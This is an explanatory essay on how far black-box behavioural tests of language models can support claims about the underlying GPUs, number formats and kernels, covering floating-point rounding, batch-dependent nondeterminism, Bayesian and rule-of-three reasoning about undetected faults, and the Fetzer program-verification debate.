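# What behavioural evaluations of an AI system can certify about its hardware and numerics

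## What lies between a model's answer and the chip that computed it?

A behavioural evaluation, which engineers also call a black-box test, judges an AI system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. Examples include benchmarks and red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formally defines a behavioural evaluation as a finite procedure that interacts with a system under a fixed protocol and reaches its outcome from observable behaviour alone.

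A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Software translates the recipe into small programs, which a chip runs using a limited number of digits for each value. The number formats, the rounding and the order of operations make up the numerics. Each of these levels is a layer, which the level above uses without examining it. An abstraction-layer failure occurs when a lower layer does not deliver what the layer above needs. The question is which statements about the lower layers a test of the model's answers can support.

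In engineering, certification is a form of conformity assessment, which the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, meaning stated needs or expectations. In certification, an independent third party issues the resulting statement, according to Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project that repeats the standard's wording. Its companion page, *Attestation*, includes the standard's note that such a statement gives assurance but no legal guarantee by itself. More generally, to certify a claim is to give evidence strong enough that others may rely on it, under stated conditions and with stated confidence. Santos-Grueiro regards behavioural tests as filters rather than absolute certification, since a test covers only the interactions it contains.

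### One request, down and up

Suppose a user asks a model to continue the words "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026). The server's ordinary processor first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. It then sends them to a graphics processing unit (GPU), the accelerator chip that does nearly all the arithmetic (Huang, Di and Li, *Not All Errors Are Equal*, 2026).

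Identical user prompts can become different inputs before the model does any arithmetic. The template that wraps a user's prompt for Meta's Llama 3.2 model normally inserts the current date. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran comparisons between GPUs that spanned two calendar days. The date alone accounted for a difference of up to 37.6% in how often prompts diverged, which looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

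The model itself comes next. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026) describes it as a stack of decoder blocks, each with an attention layer, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feedforward network, which processes each token further. Most of the computation in both is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums of products of weights and intermediate values. The GPU runs the whole prompt through the stack once to get the first new token (prefill), then makes one further pass for each later token (decode), reusing stored results from earlier passes. Researchers describe all this in ordinary mathematics, where numbers have as many digits as they need and the order of addition makes no difference, and model designers take both properties for granted.

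A GPU cannot run equations directly, so a compiler turns each block into a graph of operations, merges neighbouring operations where it safely can, and maps the result to kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation across many threads at once. Dürrmeier and Lerner counted thirteen kernels in a block of OpenAI's GPT-2, seventeen in GPT-3 and twenty-one in the newer GPT-OSS. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share an architecture, but GPT-3 has more kernels because its size led the compiler to split each normalization step into three. The model's designer relies on the compiler to preserve the function that the block computes, however it splits the operations.

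A kernel's specification doesn't fully determine its output. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) separates what a correct kernel must respect (where it rounds, and to which format) from what its programmer may choose, chiefly the order of its additions. Two correct kernels can therefore return different bits, so programmers test a kernel by checking that its output is within a tolerance of a reference, and they usually pick that tolerance by hand. One test in vLLM, a program for serving language models, allowed an absolute error of 0.5 plus half the reference value, so if the right answer was 1, anything from 0 to 2 would have passed. Shi searched the histories of eleven kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about two and a half times as often as they tightened them. The serving stack, all the software that turns weights and a request into an answer, uses these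 kernels as if they were correct.

The chip is the lowest layer. NVIDIA's GPUs have general-purpose CUDA cores and also tensor cores, which are specialized for matrix multiplication. Cooper and colleagues point out that the basic multiply-and-add instruction on CUDA cores follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and gives the same bits on every architecture. The internal arithmetic of tensor cores is officially undocumented and differs between generations. A multiplication that a programmer labels as 32-bit typically runs on tensor cores in a shorter format, TF32, unless the programmer switches this off. Programmers who write kernels also assume that the circuits work, but circuits sometimes produce wrong results without any error signal, a failure called silent data corruption.

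The model's last step produces a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which can hold about 128,000 tokens. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probability of a token with logit z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The logarithms of the probabilities at T = 1 are the log-probabilities. Software then either draws a token at random according to the probabilities or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero. In the recipe example, "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so greedy decoding picks "eggs". The processor turns the token back into letters, and the user sees only which token had the largest logit, not the values of any logits.

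### Numbers with few digits

A floating-point number is written in scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three decimal digits of precision. The number 3450 fits exactly, as 3.45 × 10³. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the machine keeps 1250 and drops the remaining 3.4.

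Computers do the same in binary. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the digits, called the significand. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give finer rounding. The main AI formats divide their bits as follows, according to Shi, Siegert's *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026), and Vasilev's *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of 109 number formats.

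| Format | Sign / exponent / significand bits | Largest value | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 6% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 12.5% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 25% |

The errors in the last column apply to values in a format's normal range; very small values lose more precision. FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so groups of 16 or 32 such numbers share a scale factor. Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually time.

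A number format's name does not fully specify how a chip will convert values to it. Vasilev gives the example of converting 1000.0 to FP8 E4M3, whose largest value is 448. Some implementations return 448, others return "not a number", and the published specification permits both. Two chips can therefore both be correctly labelled as supporting FP8 E4M3 and still give different results.

Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. Thinking Machines Lab gives a sum that anyone can try in the programming language Python, where 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

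(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Python uses 64-bit floating-point numbers here. Near 1e20, neighbouring numbers in this format are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing and the subtraction then gives zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Both results are correct floating-point arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. A single output of a matrix multiplication in GPT-3 can be a sum of 12,288 products.

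The order of addition in such sums can depend on the GPU model, the library version, or the number of requests the serving stack computes together. A system is batch-invariant if its results do not depend on the number of requests computed together. A difference between two outputs is therefore not by itself a sign of a fault, and "the correct result" means little until someone specifies a number format and the acceptable orders of addition.

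### Five things one might want to certify

Claims about these layers come in several kinds, and evidence for one may be no evidence at all for another.

An identity claim is about what is running, such as a particular GPU, number format or set of kernels. Customers have reason to ask about this because, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, some providers might quietly serve a quantized version of a model to save money.

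Adequacy is a different matter, since it requires only that the arithmetic be good enough for the task. Siegert ran five AI weather models from 52 starting dates in 2024, once in FP32 and once with the networks in FP16, and compared the forecasts with a standard record of the actual weather. The global forecast error changed by at most 1.4%. The physical quantities had to stay in FP32, because air pressure at sea level is around 100,000 pascals and the largest value FP16 can represent is 65,504. Someone who uses these forecasts could have good evidence that the arithmetic is adequate without knowing which format produced them.

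The absence of faults is harder to establish, because it is a claim about every case. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) states the general rule that one counterexample can refute such a property, but no finite set of passed tests can prove it for all situations. For example, a chip that gets one particular multiplication wrong will pass any evaluation that doesn't use that multiplication.

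Testers need to measure timing directly, because the content of an answer is poor evidence of how long it took to arrive. In Siegert's study, the largest of the five models, Aurora, did not fit into the GPU's 16 GB of memory in FP32, so Siegert moved its weights onto the chip one block at a time. This made the forecasts much slower, but on test data they were identical to the last bit.

Persistence is the claim that a result will still hold later, or on other machines. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators make an initial assessment and then assume that the provider will keep serving the same model, although providers may change both hardware and software to improve performance. Changes can also happen unintentionally, for example through autotuners, which are programs that try several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same autotuning search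 on three GPUs, and it chose the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, its choice changed for one shape in nine. A routine reinstallation could therefore alter the order of the arithmetic. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that claims about what has already happened are true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A claim of persistence needs validation, but an evaluation report only records past results.

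### Three levels of access

How much a tester can learn also depends on what the system returns. A tester who receives only text has the same access as an ordinary customer, but can still certify some claims with a stated confidence. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) describes an audit of whether an intermediary passes requests on at the reasoning effort the customer asked for. The auditor sees only the responses, and the procedure limits the probability of a false certification to 5%.

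Some providers return log-probabilities along with the text. In the recipe example, the customer would then see about −0.693 for "eggs" and −0.695 for "butter", and a change in the numerics too small to alter the word could still alter these digits. But Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log-probabilities, and those cover between 5 and 20 tokens at each position. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives 20 as the typical number for commercial services, which leaves out almost the whole vocabulary. Several closed services in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) rejected requests for log-probabilities or returned none that were usable. The numbers also come from the provider's own software, so a tester who does not trust the provider cannot assume they are genuine.

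A tester with direct access to arithmetic operations can choose the numbers that go into a kernel and read every bit that comes out. Cooper and colleagues did this with seven matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA GPUs. With NVIDIA's own library, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three chips, although the largest difference was only about five millionths of the output's scale. With kernels that fix the order of addition, all seven agreed exactly. This is still a black-box test, but of a single kernel rather than a language model. It requires access to the machine that a customer who can only send prompts doesn't have.

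## When does a passed test support a claim about a lower layer?

To get from a model's answers to the state of the chip, a tester needs an argument. It usually runs as follows:

1. The system passed the test.
2. If the layer had been faulty, the system would probably have failed.
3. So the layer is probably sound.

Test records establish the first premise. The second, the detection premise, is about how the same test would have turned out on a faulty system. Passes cannot establish it, because a test that detects nothing also produces passes. It needs other evidence, such as fault injection, in which engineers deliberately alter bits during a computation and count how often the test then fails.

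The same test can satisfy the detection premise for one claim and not for another. Siegert's weather comparison would probably have exposed arithmetic too coarse for forecasting, but not a switch between FP16 and FP32. It therefore supports the claim that the arithmetic was precise enough for forecasting, but not a claim about which of the two formats was used. A tester therefore has to say which fault, or which departure from a claim, the test would have caught.

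The word "probably" also matters, because a pass would rule out a fault only if a faulty layer always made the system fail. Otherwise, the conclusion can be wrong even when both premises are true. Suppose 999 chips in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, and the test fails 99% of faulty chips and passes 98% of sound ones. About ten faulty chips and one sound chip will pass, so a chip that passes is still about 91% likely to be faulty. The argument therefore also needs a prior probability, which is how likely a fault was before the test.

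### How far one pass moves the probability

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. If f is the prior probability of a fault, a the share of faulty systems that pass, and h the share of healthy systems that pass, then

P(fault, given a pass) = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·h)

Suppose 1% of systems are faulty and healthy systems pass a test 98% of the time. Healthy systems can fail because the model samples some tokens at random or makes ordinary mistakes. Of 10,000 systems, 9,900 are healthy, and 9,702 of those pass. If faulty systems pass 90% of the time, 90 of the 100 faulty ones also pass. The probability that a passing system is faulty is then 90 out of 9,792, or about 0.92%, which is barely below the prior of 1%. If faulty systems pass only 1% of the time, just one of them passes, and the probability falls to about 0.01%.

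| Share of faulty systems that pass | Probability of a fault after a pass | Probability of a fault after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.00% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.92% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 33% |

A healthy system gets the same result on all five tests, so you can't tell from the test report alone which row applies. In the top row, faulty and healthy systems pass equally often, so the result provides no evidence about the fault, though the test may still be useful for judging the model.

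The last column shows that a single failure proves little. Even with the sharpest test in the table, a system that fails is twice as likely to be healthy as faulty, because 198 healthy systems fail by chance and only 99 faulty ones fail. A tester can do better with a test that healthy systems hardly ever fail, such as an exact comparison with the same computation run on a trusted system. That works only if the software keeps the order of arithmetic operations fixed, since otherwise two healthy systems can return different bits.

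The results of repeating a weak test usually aren't independent. A chip that passed because the test never used its broken circuit will pass the same test again. Ten passes on the test that 90% of faulty systems pass would lower the probability of a fault from 1% to about 0.43% if the results were independent, but they lower it less when the test misses the same faults each time.

The share of faulty systems that pass is also an average over many different faults. Suppose half of the faults are gross, so that only 1% of systems with them pass, and the other half are so subtle that systems with them pass as often as healthy ones. A first pass lowers the probability of a fault from 1% to 0.51%. Further passes can never bring it below 0.5%, because a pass is no evidence against the subtle faults. After many passes, any remaining fault is almost certainly one that the test cannot detect.

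### Ways for the detection premise to fail

Different machines can give the same output. Cooper and colleagues' three GPUs did so once the kernels fixed the order of addition, so those outputs could not have identified the GPU. This is a serious problem for an identity claim but hardly matters for an adequacy claim.

A fault can also stay hidden because the test never triggers it. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, discusses a small Java procedure meant to return the next whole number after its input. Java stores this type of number in 32 bits, so the largest possible input is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Given that input, the procedure returns −2,147,483,648. It works correctly for the other 4,294,967,295 possible inputs. A tester who tried a million different inputs at random would have about a 0.02% chance of finding the fault. Someone who knew how Java stores numbers would try the largest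 one first and find it at once. Both testers would be running a black-box test, but the detection premise would be true only for the second. Knowledge of a lower layer can make a behavioural test much stronger, even if the tester never looks inside the running system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that digital systems lack the continuity that engineers rely on when they test a bridge. A bridge that carries ten tonnes without trouble will carry nine, but digital failures come from specific and non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares testing a computer with test-driving a car. An experienced motorist can learn a good deal from a short drive about how the car will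 handle a steep climb or a dirt road. In Paulson's comparison, a computer is like a car that drives beautifully but may explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

Even when a test triggers a fault, the resulting error may disappear before it reaches the output, which is called masking. In the recipe example, greedy decoding still picks "eggs" if an error lowers the logit of "butter" or any other losing token. An error that raises one of those logits changes the choice only if it lifts that logit above the one for "eggs". A tester has to measure how many errors are masked this way.

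A test exercises all the layers together. *Computational Intention* makes this point about a program that implements Euclid's algorithm for finding a greatest common divisor. Running the program to see whether it behaves as predicted also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. To learn about the program alone, the tester has to assume that everything else is correct. Someone testing a chip must instead assume that the model and the software are correct.

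If a fault in any layer would probably have made the test fail, a single pass is evidence that every layer works. A failure shows only that something went wrong, possibly in the test itself, as with the changing date in Cooper and colleagues' prompts. To find the responsible layer, the tester has to do further runs, changing one layer and keeping the others fixed.

### Fetzer's argument about programs and machines

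One possible alternative to incomplete tests is program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Whether such a proof can guarantee anything about a physical machine was bitterly disputed in the late 1980s. C.A.R. Hoare, a founder of the field, had called programming an exact science, in which the consequences of running a program can in principle be worked out from its text by deduction alone.

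In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, the philosopher Fetzer (1988) argued that this confuses algorithms with programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and deduction can settle its properties. A program that runs on a computer is a causal model of that structure, and its behaviour depends on physical events. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

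Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because verification had never been meant to give an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware. They added that researchers had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer responded, in a reply printed with the letter, that compilers and chips in use are also physical things. He distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, from "relative" verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

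Hoare allowed for the hardware in at least one place. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) quotes a passage in which he imagines that mathematicians have established the correctness of the program, the compiler and the hardware. Confidence in the results would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". A claim that there are no hardware faults is a claim about that reliability, and Hoare and Fetzer do not seem to disagree much on this point.

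The most useful reply came from the logician Jon Barwise, whose *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) first reviews the other replies. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young conceded that physical logic gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but thought the difference too small to matter. They saw verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions. John Dobson and Brian Randell held that nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly, but that a correctness proof is evidence that it will, since it excludes certain kinds of error.

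Barwise thinks both sides were dealing with an old puzzle about how mathematics can apply to the world at all. A proof is about a mathematical model of the computer. Its conclusion holds for the real computer only to the extent that the model fits, and usually no proof can establish the fit. Barwise calls confusing the model with the computer the Fallacy of Identification. But the same limit applies to a proof about a planet's orbit, and people don't abandon astronomy because of it. Barwise therefore accepts Fetzer's distinction but rejects the pessimism, since models of computers are better than most models in applied mathematics. Barwise thinks modelling the environment, including the users, is the harder problem, because many supposed program errors are really situations that the designers failed to anticipate.

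Hähnle's later reply reaches a similar result by separating the "program", a mathematical object, from the "code" that executes on a machine. On this distinction, Fetzer was right that nobody can formally verify code, but wrong to infer the same about programs. Hähnle considers the gap between them small in practice, because the tools that turn programs into code introduce few if any errors and because error correction protects memory and communication. But both reasons rest on experience with ordinary software that has an exact specification. The gap is wider for a language model, because its designers' mathematics leaves out rounding and the order of operations.

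Much of the dispute about proofs also applies to tests, though tests have the opposite strengths. A test runs on the actual chip, so its result is about the physical system, which a proof's conclusion never is, but the result covers only the runs that took place. To extend it to other runs, a tester must assume they resemble the tested ones. To extend it to a layer that nobody observed directly, the tester needs the detection premise, which rests on a model of how faults arise and spread. Barwise's warning applies to that model too. Suppose a test detects 60% of the random bit flips that engineers introduce in a simulation. That figure holds for real chips only if real faults resemble random bit flips.

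Neither testing nor verification replaces the other. Paulson reads Fetzer's argument as valid only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. He reports that engineers still test seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions they have fully verified. They test code that the proof only assumes to be right, configurations that it doesn't cover, timing and performance, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that it does what people wanted, because a proof can only show that code matches a written specification.

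### What a run of clean results shows

So far the tests have had a single result, pass or fail. A tester with thousands of results can put a number on the claim. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat a black-box test as a series of trials, each with the same probability p of failure. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record follows from setting this chance to 5%:

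(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such test series would be clean. It does not by itself mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that claim again requires a prior. With a prior that treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, that probability is also close to 95%. Under the same prior, the chance that n clean runs are followed by another n clean runs is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large.

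The bound so far concerns visible failures. For a claim about a lower layer, p should be the rate at which the fault occurs, whether or not anyone can see it. Let d be the chance that a fault, once it has occurred, changes the test result. A run then fails with probability p·d, so the rule of three bounds the product:

p·d ≤ 3/n, and therefore p ≤ 3/(n·d)

With 3,000 clean runs and d = 0.05, the bound is 3/150, or 2%, twenty times the uncorrected 0.1%. The tester would need 60,000 clean runs to bring it back to 0.1%. If d is 0.001 or less, 3,000 clean runs give no bound, because the formula then gives a maximum fault rate of 100% or more.

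Clean runs contain no information about d, because a low fault rate and a low chance of detection produce the same record. The tester has to estimate d separately. If fault injection shows with 95% confidence that d is at least 0.05, and the clean runs give their bound with 95% confidence, the combined statement holds with at least 90% confidence, because the two 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%.

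What counts as a trial depends on the type of fault. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes random hardware failures, which radiation can cause, for example, from software failures, which are systematic and disappear only when somebody changes the design. Butler and Finelli make the same distinction and add that a systematic fault can look random from outside because the inputs arrive unpredictably. For a design fault, 3,000 repetitions of one prompt may amount to a single trial, since the same input leads to the same error or to none, whereas the repetitions can be separate trials for a circuit that fails intermittently. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. This is a fair objection to a bound that ignores where the inputs came from, but it is weaker when the tester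 draws the inputs at random from actual use and limits the claim to that use.

The rate also needs a unit. Littlewood and Strigini list several that engineers use, including failures per hour, failures per demand, and the probability of completing a mission without a failure. With chips, the choice of unit can change the result a lot. Suppose a tester runs 300 prompts on each of ten chips and sees no failure. The test includes 3,000 runs but only ten chips. Even if every defective chip would have failed at least once in 300 runs, the test only puts an upper bound of about 26% on the share of defective chips in the whole stock.

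Finally, the rule of three requires that healthy systems never fail the test. If healthy systems answer 98% of a benchmark's questions correctly, they will get about 60 of 3,000 wrong, with a standard deviation of about eight. A fault that spoils one extra answer in a thousand adds three wrong answers, too few to distinguish from chance in a single series. The rule therefore suits comparisons with a reference run, where any difference beyond what correct arithmetic allows counts as a failure, but not ordinary benchmark scores.

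### Why testing stops short of very low failure rates

A bound of one in a thousand is good enough for many purposes, but safety-critical systems have much stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They explain that this figure isn't absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* gives 10⁻⁸ per hour as the order of magnitude for safety-critical systems generally, and judges that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it.

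Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate a very low failure probability. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A reliable estimate requires more than one failure, and therefore even more testing. They note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies to be tested.

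Faster testing helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a month in service and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement falls to 16 days. If the system receives ten inputs a second in service, the expected time remains 1.14 million years. Systems that work in real time usually need most of their computing power just to keep up, so a tester can't run them much faster. Somebody also has to determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

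Large AI data centres change the number of copies in this calculation. By the rule of three, a bound of 10⁻⁸ faults per chip-hour requires 300 million clean chip-hours, which is about 34,000 years on one chip but only 125 days on 100,000 chips. With d = 0.05, those 100,000 chips would need nearly seven years. The chips and software would have to stay the same throughout, and somebody would have to check all the outputs against trusted results. The bound would also be an average over the fleet, so a few bad chips could have a far higher rate.

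Reaching very low failure rates by repairing faults as they appear also takes a long time. Littlewood and Strigini describe a test of a command and control system whose programmers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and the test had taken about 22 times as long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but the test had taken about 70 times the new estimate. Frequent faults appear and are repaired first, so each later fault takes longer to find and its repair improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

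Each repair also raises doubts about the evidence gathered before it, because it can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure. The same reasoning applies when the provider of an AI service replaces a kernel or a compiler, since the earlier failure-free runs were on a different system.

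Redundancy is the usual way to make a system more reliable than its parts. Three copies compute the same result, and the system uses the majority answer. In Butler and Finelli's example, each copy fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per execution. If the failures are independent, the probability that two copies fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical faults in electrically isolated processors, but not for design faults. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran the versions on a million inputs. Coincident errors were far more frequent than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

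A tester who compares a chip with a reference run is in the same position. Agreement is good evidence that both machines are right if their designs differ, or if the suspected fault is a physical defect in one chip. But if both machines have the same chip design and kernels, they will agree on every error the design causes, so d is zero for those errors and agreement is no evidence that they are absent.

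### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, such as how the manufacturer screened the chips, how often similar chips have failed, or a proof that part of the software is correct. In Bayes' rule, this evidence determines the prior probability of a fault. Passing the test then multiplies the odds of a fault by a factor that does not depend on the prior. For the test that 1% of faulty systems pass, the factor is about 1/98. A chip from a suspicious source, with a 50% prior, ends up with about a 1% probability of a fault, the same as an untested chip in the first example. A chip with a 0.01% prior ends up at about one in a million.

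Passing the test that 90% of faulty systems pass multiplies the odds of a fault by about 0.92. If a chip's prior probability of a fault is 0.01%, a provider can cite the pass and truthfully report a probability below 0.01%, but nearly all of the support for that figure comes from the evidence behind the prior. Anyone who relies on the report should ask for that evidence rather than for the test.

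Littlewood and Strigini examined whether combining several sources of evidence could demonstrate levels of reliability that testing alone cannot. They considered test results, models of how reliability grows with repairs, models of a system's structure, and the less formal argument that good engineering practice leads to good products. Combining these seems to raise the level that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to solve the problem. One obstacle is that results from one environment may not hold in another. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and at the time nobody knew how to measure the difference between two environments and use it to convert results from one to the other. Tests therefore had to match actual use statistically. For a language model, clean runs on short English prompts are thus weak evidence about runs on long documents,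 which may use different kernels.

Later work has not removed the limit. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

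Strong priors can also be wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of extremely improbable accidents often turn out to be mistaken, and does not attribute this to dishonesty. Suppose an analysis concludes that a system fails 10⁻⁹ times per hour, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible error. A test can help here, even though it could never demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹. About 300,000 hours without a failure would make a rate of 10⁻⁵ implausible, provided that any failures would have been visible.

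## How does a rounding error change the text of an answer?

The rule of three works only if healthy systems never fail the test. Requiring two systems to return the same text for the same prompt does not meet this condition, even with greedy decoding (temperature zero), because a single healthy server often returns different texts when a prompt is repeated.

### From server load to the last digits

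Concurrency is a common explanation for why rounding changes from run to run, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that it misses the main cause. A GPU works on many parts of a sum at once, and if it adds the partial results in whatever order its cores finish, the rounding changes between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Thinking Machines Lab quotes in its argument, describes the order of addition as "determined by thread scheduling".

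Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got the same bits every time. The order in which cores finish matters only for atomic adds, in which each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. A language model's forward pass (one run through all its layers) usually uses no atomic adds, so a server that receives the same set of requests should return exactly the same outputs.

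A server computes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on the server's current load. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep all the cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores, and combine the partial sums at the end. For very small batches, the fastest kernels may also use a different tensor-core instruction, or no tensor cores at all. Each of these choices can change the order of addition, so the number of other users' requests can affect the rounding in an answer, although no content from their prompts enters it.

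The way a server divides up a single request has the same effect. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. It splits a 128-token prompt into four blocks if it processes the whole prompt at once. If the server has already stored results for the first 80 tokens, and the kernel handles these separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, so it combines five partial sums instead of four.

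### From the last digits to a different word

BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose that in the recipe example the logit of "eggs" is the sum of 0.05, 0.04 and 20, the logit of "butter" is the sum of 0.07, −0.03 and 20, and the chip rounds to BF16 after every addition.

| Order of addition | "eggs" | "butter" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 20.09 | 20.04 | eggs |
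| The two small terms first, then 20 | 20.125 | 20 | eggs |
| 20 and the first small term, then the second | 20 | 20.125 | butter |

For "eggs", the small terms add up to 0.09, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 20.125. If they are added to 20 one at a time, each is less than half a step and is rounded away. For "butter", 20.07 rounds up to 20.125, and subtracting 0.03 is not enough to bring it back down. Real kernels usually keep running totals in a longer format and round to BF16 when they store a result. But they round in every layer, so small differences still reach the logits.

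In one run reported by Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly one BF16 step in the table above. In another run of the same prompt, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model wrote "have".

Rounding errors are too small to change most tokens. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and a gap of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. Only about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. Moving from one GPU type to another changed the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16. A token flips only where the change exceeds the gap and favours the runner-up.

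These measurements explain why long texts nearly always diverge. For small x, the share of positions with a gap below x is roughly ρx, where ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17 for the models that Cooper and colleagues tested. With ρ = 0.1 and a typical change of 0.063, about 0.63% of positions are close enough to a tie. Half of the changes favour the leading token, which leaves a flip probability p of about 0.3% per token. For a text of L tokens,

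P(different text) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

This gives 61% for 300 tokens and 96% for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues made the calculation with the full range of changes instead of one typical value, and their predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured rates. That is close for a simple model that treats the gap and the change as independent.

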